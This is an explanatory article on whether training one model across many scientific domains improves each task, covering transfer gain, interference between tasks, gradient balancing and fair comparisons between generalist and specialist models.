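# Positive transfer: does training one AI model on many scientific domains make it better at each?

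## What is positive transfer, and why does it matter how narrow a model is?

In machine learning, positive transfer means that a model gets better at one task because it was also trained on others. For example, in *Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction*, Kelley (2020) reports that his neural network for predicting gene activity from human DNA became more accurate when he added mouse DNA to its training data.

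Training on both human and mouse data could instead have made the model worse. Mice regulate their genes much as people do, but not exactly, and a network of fixed size has less capacity for each species when it must fit both. Researchers call it negative transfer when data from another domain makes a model worse, and they see it often enough that broader training can't be assumed to be harmless.

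This question now matters in practice because laboratories are building single models that cover many species, kinds of molecule or physical systems, often hoping that training on each subject will improve the model's performance on the others. It also matters to people who want to keep scientific AI narrow for safety, since a narrow model would miss any gains from broader training.

### Tasks, domains and modalities

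A task is one prediction or control problem with its own data and score, such as predicting whether a molecule binds a given protein or steering a robot arm to stack blocks. A domain is a body of data with a common subject or source, such as fluid flow, mouse genomes or chest X-rays, and one domain can hold many tasks. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, DNA sequence or a signal measured along the genome.

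Genomics has examples of all of these. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along them. These include how active each gene is, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, and how the cell splices its RNA, meaning how it cuts pieces out of the copy of a gene and joins up the rest. Each kind of measurement is a modality. The human and mouse genomes are two domains, and predicting whether a mutation will disrupt splicing is a task.

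A specialist is a model trained for only one task or domain, such as SpliceAI, an older network that predicts where splicing happens. A generalist is a model with one set of weights trained on many tasks or domains. AlphaGenome is a generalist compared with SpliceAI, but very narrow compared with a chatbot. Some generalists are mixtures of experts, which contain several parallel sub-networks and a component called a router that activates a few of them for each input. Such a model can reserve part of its capacity for one subject and share the rest across subjects.

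### Ways of training on more than one thing

A neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a developer feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers judge the network by its error on examples held back from training, because it can get its training examples right by memorising them. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and using only the target task's data.

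Joint training, also called multitask training, mixes examples from several tasks or domains in the same run, so they all update the same weights. The tasks usually share most of the network, and each has its own small output layer. In Kelley's network, only the final layer differed between human and mouse. Caruana wrote in *Multitask Learning* (1997), the classic statement of the idea, that "what is learned for each task can help other tasks be learned better".

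The other common approach is to train in stages. Developers first pretrain a model on broad data, then fine-tune it by training it further on data for the task they want. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, did this with Aurora, a forecasting model from Microsoft Research and its partners. They pretrained it on more than a million hours of mostly atmospheric data, solely to predict conditions six hours ahead, which took about two and a half weeks on 32 processors. They then fine-tuned it for air pollution, ocean waves and high-resolution weather. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining and can work with little data, which is a large part of its appeal in sciences where measurements are expensive.

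A model like Aurora is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by a Stanford research centre, introduced the term.

Joint training produces one model that does all the tasks, whereas fine-tuning may produce a model that does only one, and does it well partly because of data from other domains. For example, a version of Aurora tuned for air pollution was first trained on a much broader range of data than that task covers.

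### The transfer formula

Call the task of interest A and the additional data B. The gain on A from B is then

gain = (error on A after training on A alone) − (error on A after training on A and B)

The error is always measured on the same held-out examples from A. Transfer is positive when the gain is above zero and negative when it is below zero. For scores where higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction is reversed.

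*When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) calls this quantity transfer gain and uses it to decide how many examples to borrow from another dataset. Its method estimates the gain and stops borrowing when the estimate no longer supports it. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) reverses the sign of the difference and calls it the "negative transfer gap", so a positive gap means harm. The formula also covers pretraining on B and then fine-tuning on A.

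Suppose a chemist trains a network to predict whether molecules dissolve in water, and it gets 20 of 100 test molecules wrong. She trains the same network again on the same solubility data plus measurements of which molecules cross a cell membrane, and this time it gets 17 wrong. The gain on solubility is 20 − 17 = 3 molecules per hundred. If the second network had got 24 wrong, the gain would have been −4.

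The gain for membrane crossing is measured separately and may differ from the gain for solubility. For example, a network trained only on the membrane data might make 10 errors per hundred predictions on that task, while the joint network makes 12. In that case, adding the membrane data improved the solubility predictions, but adding the solubility data made the membrane predictions worse.

Suppose a rival laboratory has a solubility specialist of a different design that makes only 15 errors. The chemist's joint network makes 17, so it loses to the specialist, but transfer was still positive because her own network makes 20 errors without the membrane data. Conversely, if her joint network made 24 errors and the best rival made 30, she would have the best solubility model available, even though adding the membrane data had raised her network's errors from 20 to 24.

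Wang and colleagues included this point in their definition, which compares one algorithm with itself, with and without the other data. They call it misleading to compare only with the best algorithm that uses the target data alone, since any difference may then come from the algorithms. A matched comparison follows the same principle by varying the other data while keeping the architecture, model size, training effort and the target task's own data fixed. One way to do this is a careful ablation of the training data. An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient, such as a dataset, to measure what it contributed.

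Positive transfer has to be judged task by task, because joint training can help a model on one task, make little difference on another and hurt it on a third. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) compares a set of vision specialists with one generalist, all made from the same video generator. Joint training consistently helped with separating foreground objects from their background. It made little difference to picking out an object from a verbal description, and it severely degraded the estimation of human body positions in three dimensions.

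Gains near zero are also common. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) studied models for networks of linked items and found that joint training improved one of three task types and made almost no difference to the other two. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) found a clear loss in models that learn to predict how Atari games unfold. With the number of weights fixed, one model for 26 games reconstructed the games less accurately than 26 models with one game each.

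### Three claims that people run together

Announcements of generalist models tend to blend three statements:

1. One model can do many tasks.
2. It does each of them about as well as a specialist.
3. It does each of them better because it also learned the others.

Only the last is positive transfer, and evidence for the other two does little to support it.

A model can do many tasks without any positive transfer between them. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that uses the same weights for about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. This was a striking piece of engineering. But 600 separate specialists saved in one file, with a switch that picks the right one for each input, could also do 600 tasks. That bundle would do each task exactly as well as a specialist,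 so its transfer gain would be zero on every one. A large enough network could, in principle, come close to this if separate parts of it handled each task. The newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, raised a similar objection in *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*. Its editors were less interested in one giant network doing what 600 smaller ones could than in the signs that Gato's training helped it learn new tasks.

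Matching the specialists is a stronger claim, and it may be the only one that matters to someone who simply wants a good tool. It doesn't explain why the generalist does well, though. AlphaGenome matches or beats the strongest outside models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does. It also reads longer stretches of DNA than most of those models and makes finer-grained predictions than many of them. Either difference could account for a win, so these results alone aren't evidence of transfer. To find out what the variety of data contributed, Avsec and colleagues had to run ablations, training versions of the model on one group of modalities at a time. The full model generally did better than these versions, but the benefit depended on the task. For mutations that change how accessible the DNA is, training on accessibility data alone worked well.

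Li, Liu and colleagues make all three claims in *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026). Their model, LOGOS, represents proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials as sequences in a shared notation, and they offer it as early evidence that "one model fits all" is feasible in the natural sciences. The results clearly show that one model can handle such different objects, but its performance against specialists is good but uneven. At designing a molecule to fit a given pocket in a protein, the largest LOGOS model gets a better score for predicted binding (−7.76, where lower is better) than the best specialist in the comparison (−7.38). At finding the pockets, it trails a specialist program called P2Rank, with a success rate of 66.5% against 72.0% on one test set. P2Rank had the advantage of using the protein's three-dimensional structure, and its predictions had also supplied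 training labels for LOGOS.

The evidence for transfer comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four tasks together and on each task alone. The joint version did better on all four. Unlike the scores against outside specialists, this comparison directly tests whether the tasks help one another. But the experiment varied only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show how much the broad pretraining contributed.

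### Why the answer matters for narrow models

Suppose a company only wants the best possible model of protein structure. If training on other subjects reliably improves protein predictions, the company and its competitors have a reason to broaden their models anyway. If the gain is about zero, a narrow model is nearly as accurate as a broad one, though it may be less convenient, since one general model can be easier to maintain than a dozen specialized ones. If transfer is negative, training on other subjects makes protein predictions worse, and the company is better off with a narrow model.

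Bodnar and colleagues had only a few years of good air pollution data for their Aurora model. The version they pretrained on other Earth data beat one trained from scratch on every pollution target, by 54% on average, so even a developer who cared only about air pollution would have a reason to use other data. But that other data was closely related to air pollution. It consisted mostly of weather forecasts, reconstructions of past weather and climate simulations, and the atmosphere that carries heat and moisture also carries pollutants. The gain is a reason to add more weather data, but not yet a reason to add protein sequences or English text. How closely related domains must be for transfer to work therefore matters as much as whether transfer helps or hurts. If it works only between closely related domains, developers will broaden their models only a little.

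"Narrow" is a loose term. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building artificial general intelligence, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, and gives DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold as an example. Under this definition, a model trained jointly on many related tasks could still count as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether to treat narrow and general as two categories or as the ends of a scale with several levels. The scale is more useful for studying transfer, because a developer can add one neighbouring domain at a time and observe the effect.

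A narrow system can excel at its one task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rates AlphaFold as superhuman at predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. But AlphaFold's performance alone doesn't show whether adding training data from other fields would have made it better or worse. The industry's shift towards generalist systems, which the paper also describes, doesn't settle the question either, since companies may build generalists because customers want one product, regardless of how well it performs on each task.

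*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says the breadth of a model's training data and the range of tasks it can serve could separate foundation models from narrow ones, but warns that both may be too vague for a legal definition. A model with broad training data can also have a narrow use. For example, a developer could pretrain a model on a great variety of data, fine-tune it for a single scientific task and release only the fine-tuned version. If broad training helps, developers will want to build this kind of specialist, and they will need a broad model first.

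## Why can learning one task help or harm another?

When a network trains on two tasks, examples of both change the same weights. If the tasks depend on similar calculations, training on one improves calculations the network also uses for the other, but if they depend on different ones, it can undo what the network learned from the other. Many pairs of tasks both help and harm each other, and the transfer gain measures only the net result.

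### How another task can help

A network's early layers turn the raw input into features, which are intermediate quantities such as the position of a road's edge in a camera image. Its last layer combines the features into an answer. Caruana attributed most of the benefit of joint training to features that two tasks share, and he tested his explanations on artificial problems.

The simplest benefit is more data for learning shared features. The chemist's two tasks, predicting solubility and membrane crossing, both depend on how oily a molecule is. A network trained on both tasks can use both sets of measurements to learn to estimate oiliness, even if the solubility measurements alone are too few to learn it well.

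Joint training can help even when both sets cover the same molecules, because laboratory measurements contain random errors. If the errors in the two sets are independent, they partly cancel when the network fits both. Averaging two equally noisy signals, for example, halves the variance of the noise. The network can then learn more accurate features, which also makes it easier to identify the inputs that matter when there are many inputs and few examples.

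An easier task can also act as a hint. A network may never find a useful feature if its main task depends on that feature in a complicated way. In Caruana's road simulator, networks trained only to steer often ignored lane markings, which take up little of the image and are sometimes missing. He added eight tasks, such as locating the centre line, which forced the network to represent the markings. The network trained with these extra tasks had a steering error 16% lower than that of the best network trained only to steer.

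Finally, extra tasks can act as regularisation, meaning anything that makes a network less likely to memorise its training examples. Weights that must also fit a second task are less able to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. In principle, even an unrelated task could help in this way. Caruana tested this by shuffling the extra tasks' labels among the training examples, so that they no longer matched their inputs. The joint networks then did only about as well as single-task ones, so on his problems the benefit came from the information in the extra labels.

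Baxter, in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), worked out how much data sharing could save. He assumed an "environment" of related tasks, such as recognising the different characters of a script, for which one set of features would serve. The number of examples needed per task then grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task needs if the right features are already known, and b reflects how hard the features are to find. For example, let a be 100 and b be 10,000, and ignore constant factors. One task alone needs 10,100 examples, but ten tasks need 1,100 each and a hundred tasks need 200 each. The tasks split the cost of finding the features, while each still pays the cost a in full. Baxter also proved that features learned on enough tasks will probably suit new tasks from the same environment, which is the basic argument for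 pretraining.

The theory assumes that the tasks are related, so a developer can't use it to find out whether, say, protein data and weather data are related. Caruana also objected that its guarantees were so loose that he could construct problems where adding tasks made a network worse without contradicting the theory. The theory also assumes that the shared layer doesn't need to grow with the number of tasks, but he usually needed a larger one when he added tasks.

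### How another task can do harm

One cause of harm is too little capacity. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed simple linear networks with one shared part and a separate output for each task. If the shared part has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, it can hold a separate solution for each, and transfer may not occur. If it has fewer, the tasks have to share, which can help or harm them. However, real networks may share features even when they have room to keep the tasks apart, since Caruana found that joint networks beat single-task ones even when the joint network was larger than all the single-task networks combined.

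Larger models seem to have less interference between tasks. In machine translation, *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports that a standard model with 176 million weights had much less interference between languages than smaller ones, and that in still larger models, training on one language began to improve translation in others. Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reasoning4Sciences*, say that small specialised models often beat large general ones in science partly because general models use capacity on web text and casual conversation. That is plausible, but they don't test it. They also point out that developers can train specialised models against checkable answers, which could explain the same results.

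Tasks can also pull the weights in opposite directions. For each task, training computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the error rises as that weight increases. Training then moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Take a network with only two weights, and let task A's gradient be (2, 1) and task B's be (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the inner product:

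2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1

A negative inner product means the gradients conflict, so a small gradient step that lowers B's error raises A's. If the step is 0.01 times B's gradient, A's error rises by about 0.01.

Joint training follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 2). This lowers A's error by about 0.04 and B's by about 0.01, so both tasks improve, though each improves less than it would from a step along its own gradient. If A's gradient were three times as large, (6, 3), the sum would be (5, 4), and A's error would fall by 0.42 while B's rose by 0.01.

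Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, also argue that conflict between gradients isn't harmful on its own. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the error surface is sharply curved. On such a surface, the gradient changes a lot within a single step, so the step can help the task with the larger gradient less than expected and hurt the other task more.

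Unequal dataset sizes cause a similar imbalance. If A has a million examples, B has a thousand, and training draws from them in proportion to their sizes, only 0.1% of the examples come from B. Drawing equally from both repeats B's few examples so often that the network may memorise them. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) identifies imbalance as a cause of interference and uses a compromise called temperature sampling, which raises each dataset's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 5, B's share rises from 0.1% to about 20%.

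Labels can also mean different things in different datasets. One hospital may label an X-ray "pneumonia" because a radiologist thought so, and another only after a laboratory test. The same image can then have a different label at each hospital, and a network with a single output for both cannot match the two labels. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) tested an extreme version with small pictures of clothing, split into two halves that were treated as separate tasks. Adding the second half with its correct labels improved accuracy on the first half, but scrambling those labels reduced accuracy to below the level reached by training on the first half alone.

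### A worked example

Estimating an average is much simpler than training a network, but it shows how relatedness and the amount of data interact. Suppose task A is to estimate an average from 5 measurements, each with variance 1. The expected squared error of their mean is 1/5 = 0.2. Task B has 1,000 such measurements, but its true average differs from A's by d. Using B's mean as the estimate for A gives an expected squared error of d² + 0.001, where d² comes from the difference between the tasks and 0.001 from the noise left in B's mean.

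At d = 0.3 the error is 0.091, less than half the error from A's own data. At d = 1 it is 1.001, five times the error from A's own data.

A better method mixes the two means, with weight w on B's and 1 − w on A's. If a and b are the errors from using A's mean alone and B's mean alone, the mixture has error

(1 − w)²a + w²b

This is smallest at w = a/(a + b), where it equals ab/(a + b). The table also shows the case where A has 100 measurements.

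| A's measurements | d | Error, A alone | Error, B alone | Error, best mixture | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.063 | 69% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 1.001 | 0.167 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.001 | 0.010 | 1% |

At d = 0.3, B's data cut the error by more than two thirds when A has 5 measurements, but only by about a tenth when A has 100. The gain therefore depends on how closely related the tasks are and how scarce A's data are. A learner that weighted every source perfectly would never suffer negative transfer, meaning it would never do worse than with A's data alone, because it could always set B's weight to zero.

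Harm comes from giving B too much weight, which is easy to do by pooling the data. Suppose d = 1 and the learner averages all the measurements equally. Adding one measurement from B to A's five lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.194, but adding two raises it to 0.224. If d were 0.3, adding any number of B's measurements would lower the error.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, proved a similar result for a regression model that shares its weights between two tasks. In their simulation, the target task had 300 examples with 100 input variables each. When the true rules of the two tasks were close, any amount of data from the other task helped. At intermediate distances, the extra data helped only up to a certain amount, and at larger distances it always hurt.

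Choosing the right weight requires knowing d, which is hard to estimate from scarce data. With 5 measurements, A's mean is typically off by about 0.45, so the learner can't reliably distinguish a difference of 0.3 from no difference. It is therefore hardest to judge whether outside data are suitable for the tasks that need them most.

In *Multi-Task Averaging*, Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik (2011) studied this problem for any number of averages. They derived the best amount of sharing between two tasks, which depends on the difference between the tasks' true averages, and used an estimate of that difference in their method. Their standard method sometimes did worse than separate averages when the true averages were far apart. A more cautious version that shared less beat separate averages in all their simulations with more than two tasks.

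### Where the example differs from a neural network

No single weight in a network controls how much learning task B affects performance on task A. A developer can change how often B's examples appear in training, but that affects every shared feature at once, both those that help A and those that harm it.

Whether one task helps another can also depend on how their inputs are distributed, so a single number like d can't fully describe how related they are. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two source tasks follow the same true rule but have differently distributed inputs, and one improves the target task while the other harms it.

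Training also doesn't reliably find the best solution. The mixture's error has a single minimum that is easy to compute, but a network can settle on any of many solutions, and a second task can change which one it finds. Caruana built two tasks that each had two good solutions, one of which they shared. Networks trained on both tasks usually found the shared solution. He also found that joint training often hurt if he stopped it at the wrong moment, because a network learns tasks at different speeds and may start memorising the training data for one while it is still improving on another.

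A developer can still compare joint and separate training on held-out data and keep the better model. This protects the final product from harmful transfer, but it requires extra training runs and doesn't improve the joint model.

### Balancing gradients and grouping tasks

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent interference during training. Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients. In the earlier example, it changes A's gradient from (6, 3) to (4.5, 4.5) and B's from (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 1.2), so that each has an inner product of zero with the other task's original gradient. A step along their sum lowers A's error by 0.405 instead of 0.42, and B's error falls by 0.018 instead of rising. Yu and colleagues reported large improvements, including gains of more than 30 percentage points on some tasks that a network learns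 by trial and error. Other methods rescale the gradients so that all tasks learn at similar rates, or look for a step that lowers every task's error.

Later tests were much less favourable to these methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of them with simply adding up the tasks' errors. When they added ordinary regularisation to the simple approach, no specialised method consistently beat it. They suggest that the specialised methods had worked partly by acting as regularisation.

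Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages at once. For French with Chinese and French with German, every balancing method gave a trade-off that fixed proportions of training data could also produce. The third pair was less equal, with 41 million examples for French and 610,000 for Romanian. A fixed mixture of roughly 70% French and 30% Romanian was best for both languages, and the balancing methods did significantly worse.

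The balancing methods were also slow. One that needed a separate gradient for each task cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With similar computation, Xin and colleagues could train a model with four times as many layers, which improved results on both French and Chinese. They also found that the choice of learning rates to try could change the results far more than random variation between runs, so a new method can look better merely because its developers tuned it more carefully.

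Balancing may still be useful despite these results. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) identifies cases, even in linear networks, where fixed weights can't reach every possible trade-off between tasks. Researchers keep proposing new balancing methods, such as the one in *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026), but anyone who reports a gain from such a method should compare the method with well-tuned fixed weights.

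Some evidence also suggests that conflict between gradients is the wrong thing to fix. Mueller and colleagues trained image classifiers on three target tasks, each with many different sets of companion tasks. More conflict made training worse by several measures, but it had almost no relation to accuracy on new images. For recognising fish, the companion tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy. The relative size of the gradients may matter more than their direction. *AutoScale* (2025) finds that, among 19 sets of fixed weights, those with more evenly sized gradients tended to give better results.

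Another remedy is to train tasks together only if they help one another. Finding the right groups by trial takes a lot of computation, since even ten tasks can form 1,023 groups. Results from Mueller and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity is an unreliable way to choose them. Yang and colleagues instead add data from another task gradually and stop when performance on the target task drops. In 15 tests on text classification, this took 65% less computation than ordinary joint training, with no loss of accuracy. Developers can also use a mixture of experts to keep tasks partly separate.

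Caruana suspected in 1997 that there might never be a theory that reliably predicts which tasks will help each other, and he advised testing joint training on each new problem. In 2024 Mueller and colleagues tested measures of the training process and still found none that predicted which tasks would help each other.

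## What would a fair comparison with specialists look like?

Researchers mostly test for transfer in four ways. They compare a generalist with the best published specialist, with the same network trained on one task, or with a version of itself trained without one of the datasets. They also compare a pretrained network with one trained from scratch. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

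### Published specialists and single-task versions

As with AlphaGenome, a generalist's win over the best published specialist isn't evidence of transfer, because the two models may also differ in size, design and training effort. Comparing the generalist with the same network trained on only one task removes most of these differences.

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a network trained jointly to diagnose engine faults and predict how long an engine will last. The paper compares it first with single-task networks of other designs, then with versions of the same network trained on each task separately. The separately trained versions scored slightly better than the joint one, and the paper concludes that the joint model's advantage is cheaper deployment, not accuracy.

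*To Learn is to Wander*, which introduced the WANDER model in October 2026, has more favourable results. WANDER does three kinds of task on networks of linked items. It fills in missing facts in knowledge graphs, where links have types such as "treats" or "causes". It predicts missing links in networks with only one type of link, such as co-authorship. It also labels items, for example by assigning a topic to each paper in a citation network.

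| Task | Best outside model | WANDER, one task | WANDER, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts (mean reciprocal rank) | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.399 |
| Missing links (recall, %) | 38.82 | 40.37 | 43.39 |
| Labels (accuracy, %) | 66.55 | 67.69 | 68.20 |

Recall here is the share of the true missing links that appear among the model's top 20 suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's list, so a perfect model scores 1.

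The single-task versions of WANDER beat the best outside model on all three averages, so most of WANDER's lead on missing facts and labels does not come from joint training. On missing links, joint training accounts for about 3.0 points of the 4.6-point lead.

Each single-task version got as many training steps as its task received in the joint run. The extra 3 points should therefore come from the other tasks, apart from any chance difference between training runs. But link prediction took up only about 110,000 of the joint run's 700,000 steps, so the joint model trained for more than six times as many steps as the link-prediction version. The link-prediction examples were computer-generated, so the developers could have spent the other 590,000 steps on new ones. The experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped more than the other tasks did.

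### What to hold fixed

Researchers can match the training effort of a specialist and a multi-domain model in two ways. Giving both the same number of steps on the target task shows whether data from other domains add anything. Giving both the same total computation shows whether training on those data is a better use of that computation than more training on the target task. When the target data are scarce, extra steps only repeat the same examples, so the specialist should stop training when its error on held-out data stops falling.

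*Maco-RL* (2026) compares one generalist with a set of specialists. An agent trained on three kinds of computer task averaged 68.4%, while three specialists averaged 64.3% and together used slightly more computation (13,091 hours, against the generalist's 12,572). A company that wants all three skills can compare these totals directly. However, each specialist had on average about a third of the generalist's budget, which leaves the same uncertainty as with WANDER.

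Holding network size fixed can leave the generalist with too little capacity. *You Only Train Once* (2025) describes a method for selecting a small set of informative biological measurements. With identical networks, single-task training did better than joint training. When the developers added one layer to the joint network, it matched or beat the single-task one. But the single-task network stayed the same size, so the extra layer alone might explain some of the improvement.

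A fairer comparison would test joint and single-task training at several model sizes. In *UMA* (2025), which covers models that simulate atoms, small networks of the ordinary kind always did worse with joint training, but large ones trained jointly outperformed single-task networks of the same design and size.

### Pretraining and leaving data out

A pretrained network has usually been trained on far more data, with far more computation, than one trained from scratch. If it does better, as Aurora did on air pollution, the pretraining was useful, but the benefit may have come from the amount of data rather than its variety. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), a pretrained model reached about the same final performance as one trained from scratch after about a million fewer examples, but this comparison leaves out the roughly 20 million synthetic examples used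 in pretraining.

A comparison is fairer when the network without pretraining is trained for longer. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) did this for images of cells, and pretraining still raised one network's accuracy from 87.8% to 90.5%. To find out whether the variety of the pretraining data matters, researchers would also need a network pretrained for just as long on the same amount of data from the target domain alone.

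Training the model without one dataset is a more direct test of what that dataset contributes. Ideally, researchers replace it with the same amount of other data, so that any drop in performance isn't just the result of having less data. The test can still understate a dataset's contribution if another dataset provides the same information. If mouse and rat DNA are interchangeable for some task, removing either one makes no difference, even though removing both would make the model worse at it.

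Adding tasks one at a time can reveal this kind of overlap. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) added tasks this way to a particle-physics network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. At equal computation, each of five extra tasks improved classification when added alone, though none helped as much as all five together. Three of them each gave most of the full gain, so removing any one of those three would probably have reduced it only slightly.

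### Forty genome models

Retraining large models is expensive, so researchers often compare models that others have already trained. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 genome models on 100 tasks in 13 categories. It kept each model's weights frozen and trained only a simple classifier on the model's output, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a yes-or-no task, it uses the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

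(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. For example, suppose 10 of 100 DNA sequences are enhancers, which are stretches that boost a gene's activity. A model that finds 5 of them and wrongly flags 5 others scores

(5 × 85 − 5 × 5) / √(10 × 10 × 90 × 90) = 400/900 ≈ 0.44

If 90% of the correct answers on a test are "no", a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but its Matthews correlation is 0 by convention. The coefficient is therefore more informative than accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other.

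Nineteen of the models had trained on the DNA of many species, and 13 on human DNA alone. The multi-species models averaged 0.525 and the human-only models 0.433, a raw gap of 0.092. But the groups also differ in model size. The largest human-only model has 265 million weights, whereas six of the multi-species models have a billion or more.

Ledneva and colleagues therefore also compared six pairs of models. The models in each pair use the same type of network, split DNA into units in the same way and differ in size by at most a factor of two. Across these pairs, the average gain from multi-species training was only 0.018, about a fifth of the raw gap.

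| Task category | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairs won by the multi-species model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatin accessibility | +0.096 | +0.076 | 6 of 6 |
| Histone marks | +0.076 | +0.017 | 5 of 6 |
| Regulatory elements | +0.056 | +0.003 | 3 of 6 |
| Enhancers | +0.051 | +0.005 | 4 of 6 |
| Transcription factor binding | +0.028 | −0.003 | 3 of 6 |
| All 13 categories | +0.092 | +0.018 | 5 of 6 |

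In the matched pairs, the advantage of multi-species models almost disappears for enhancers and for transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Most of the advantage remains for chromatin accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins), but that category contains only one task.

Even the gain of 0.018 is uncertain. Four of the six pairs compare the same two multi-species models with the same two human-only models. The other two pairs show a gain of 0.071 and a loss of 0.051. Without the first, the average gain would be 0.007, and without the second, it would be 0.032. The models in a pair may also differ in how long they trained and on how much DNA. The results are consistent with a small positive transfer concentrated in a few categories, but they don't establish it.

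Breadth may also matter less than relevance, though the evidence here is only one pair of models with three billion weights each. The model trained on selected genes from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) beat the one trained on a broader mixture of species by 0.063.

Ledneva and colleagues also report "negative transfer" from human to plant DNA. Models trained only on human DNA averaged 0.164 at recognising a type of plant RNA, while plant-trained models averaged 0.347. This shows that human DNA is a poor substitute for plant DNA, but they didn't test whether adding human DNA to a plant model's training makes the model worse.

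### How a good comparison can still mislead

Even a matched comparison can be misleading if information about the test answers gets into the training data, a problem called leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes it as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in applications of machine learning. Generalists are particularly at risk because every added dataset may overlap with the test set. Suppose a chemist tests a network on the solubility of 100 molecules, then adds another laboratory's dataset to the training data that includes the solubility of 50 of them. The network can memorise those 50 answers, and the improvement will look like transfer.

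Close relatives of test items in the training data can cause the same problem, so geneticists try to keep related human and mouse sequences in the same data split. WANDER's developers found that some test links also appeared in reverse in the training data, and they removed those links from the test. One rival model came in two versions pretrained on different data, and for each test they used the version that hadn't been pretrained on that test's dataset.

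Accuracy can improve on average while getting worse on some tasks. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained networks with otherwise identical ones that have random weights. Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points across 183 comparisons, but lowered it in 53 of them.

Small gains can also come from luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests models of electrical activity in the brain. Scores for two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Anyone who tried only one random version could easily mistake such a difference for a benefit of pretraining.

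The result can also depend on which specialist the researchers choose. In a brain-scan competition described in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), 16 of 19 pretrained models ranked above one conventionally trained baseline, but only two ranked above another baseline trained on data from the same domain as the test.

A poorly tuned specialist makes a generalist look better than it is. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested this in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting. On 18 genomics tasks, their tuned networks averaged 0.761 without pretraining, while the best foundation model averaged 0.725. In forecasting, they used a century-old method that predicts the next value from a weighted sum of past ones. Earlier tests had limited a version of it to at most five past steps, and its average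 error was 0.896. With up to 512 steps, the error fell to 0.551, about the same as for a foundation model with 385 million weights, though the best foundation model reached 0.538.

Xu and colleagues' results show that many reported wins over specialists were wins over weak specialists. They don't show that pretraining did harm. Xu and colleagues searched for a good network design for each genomics and satellite task, so their specialists differed from the foundation models in design as well as pretraining. The same pretraining might have improved the tuned networks too.

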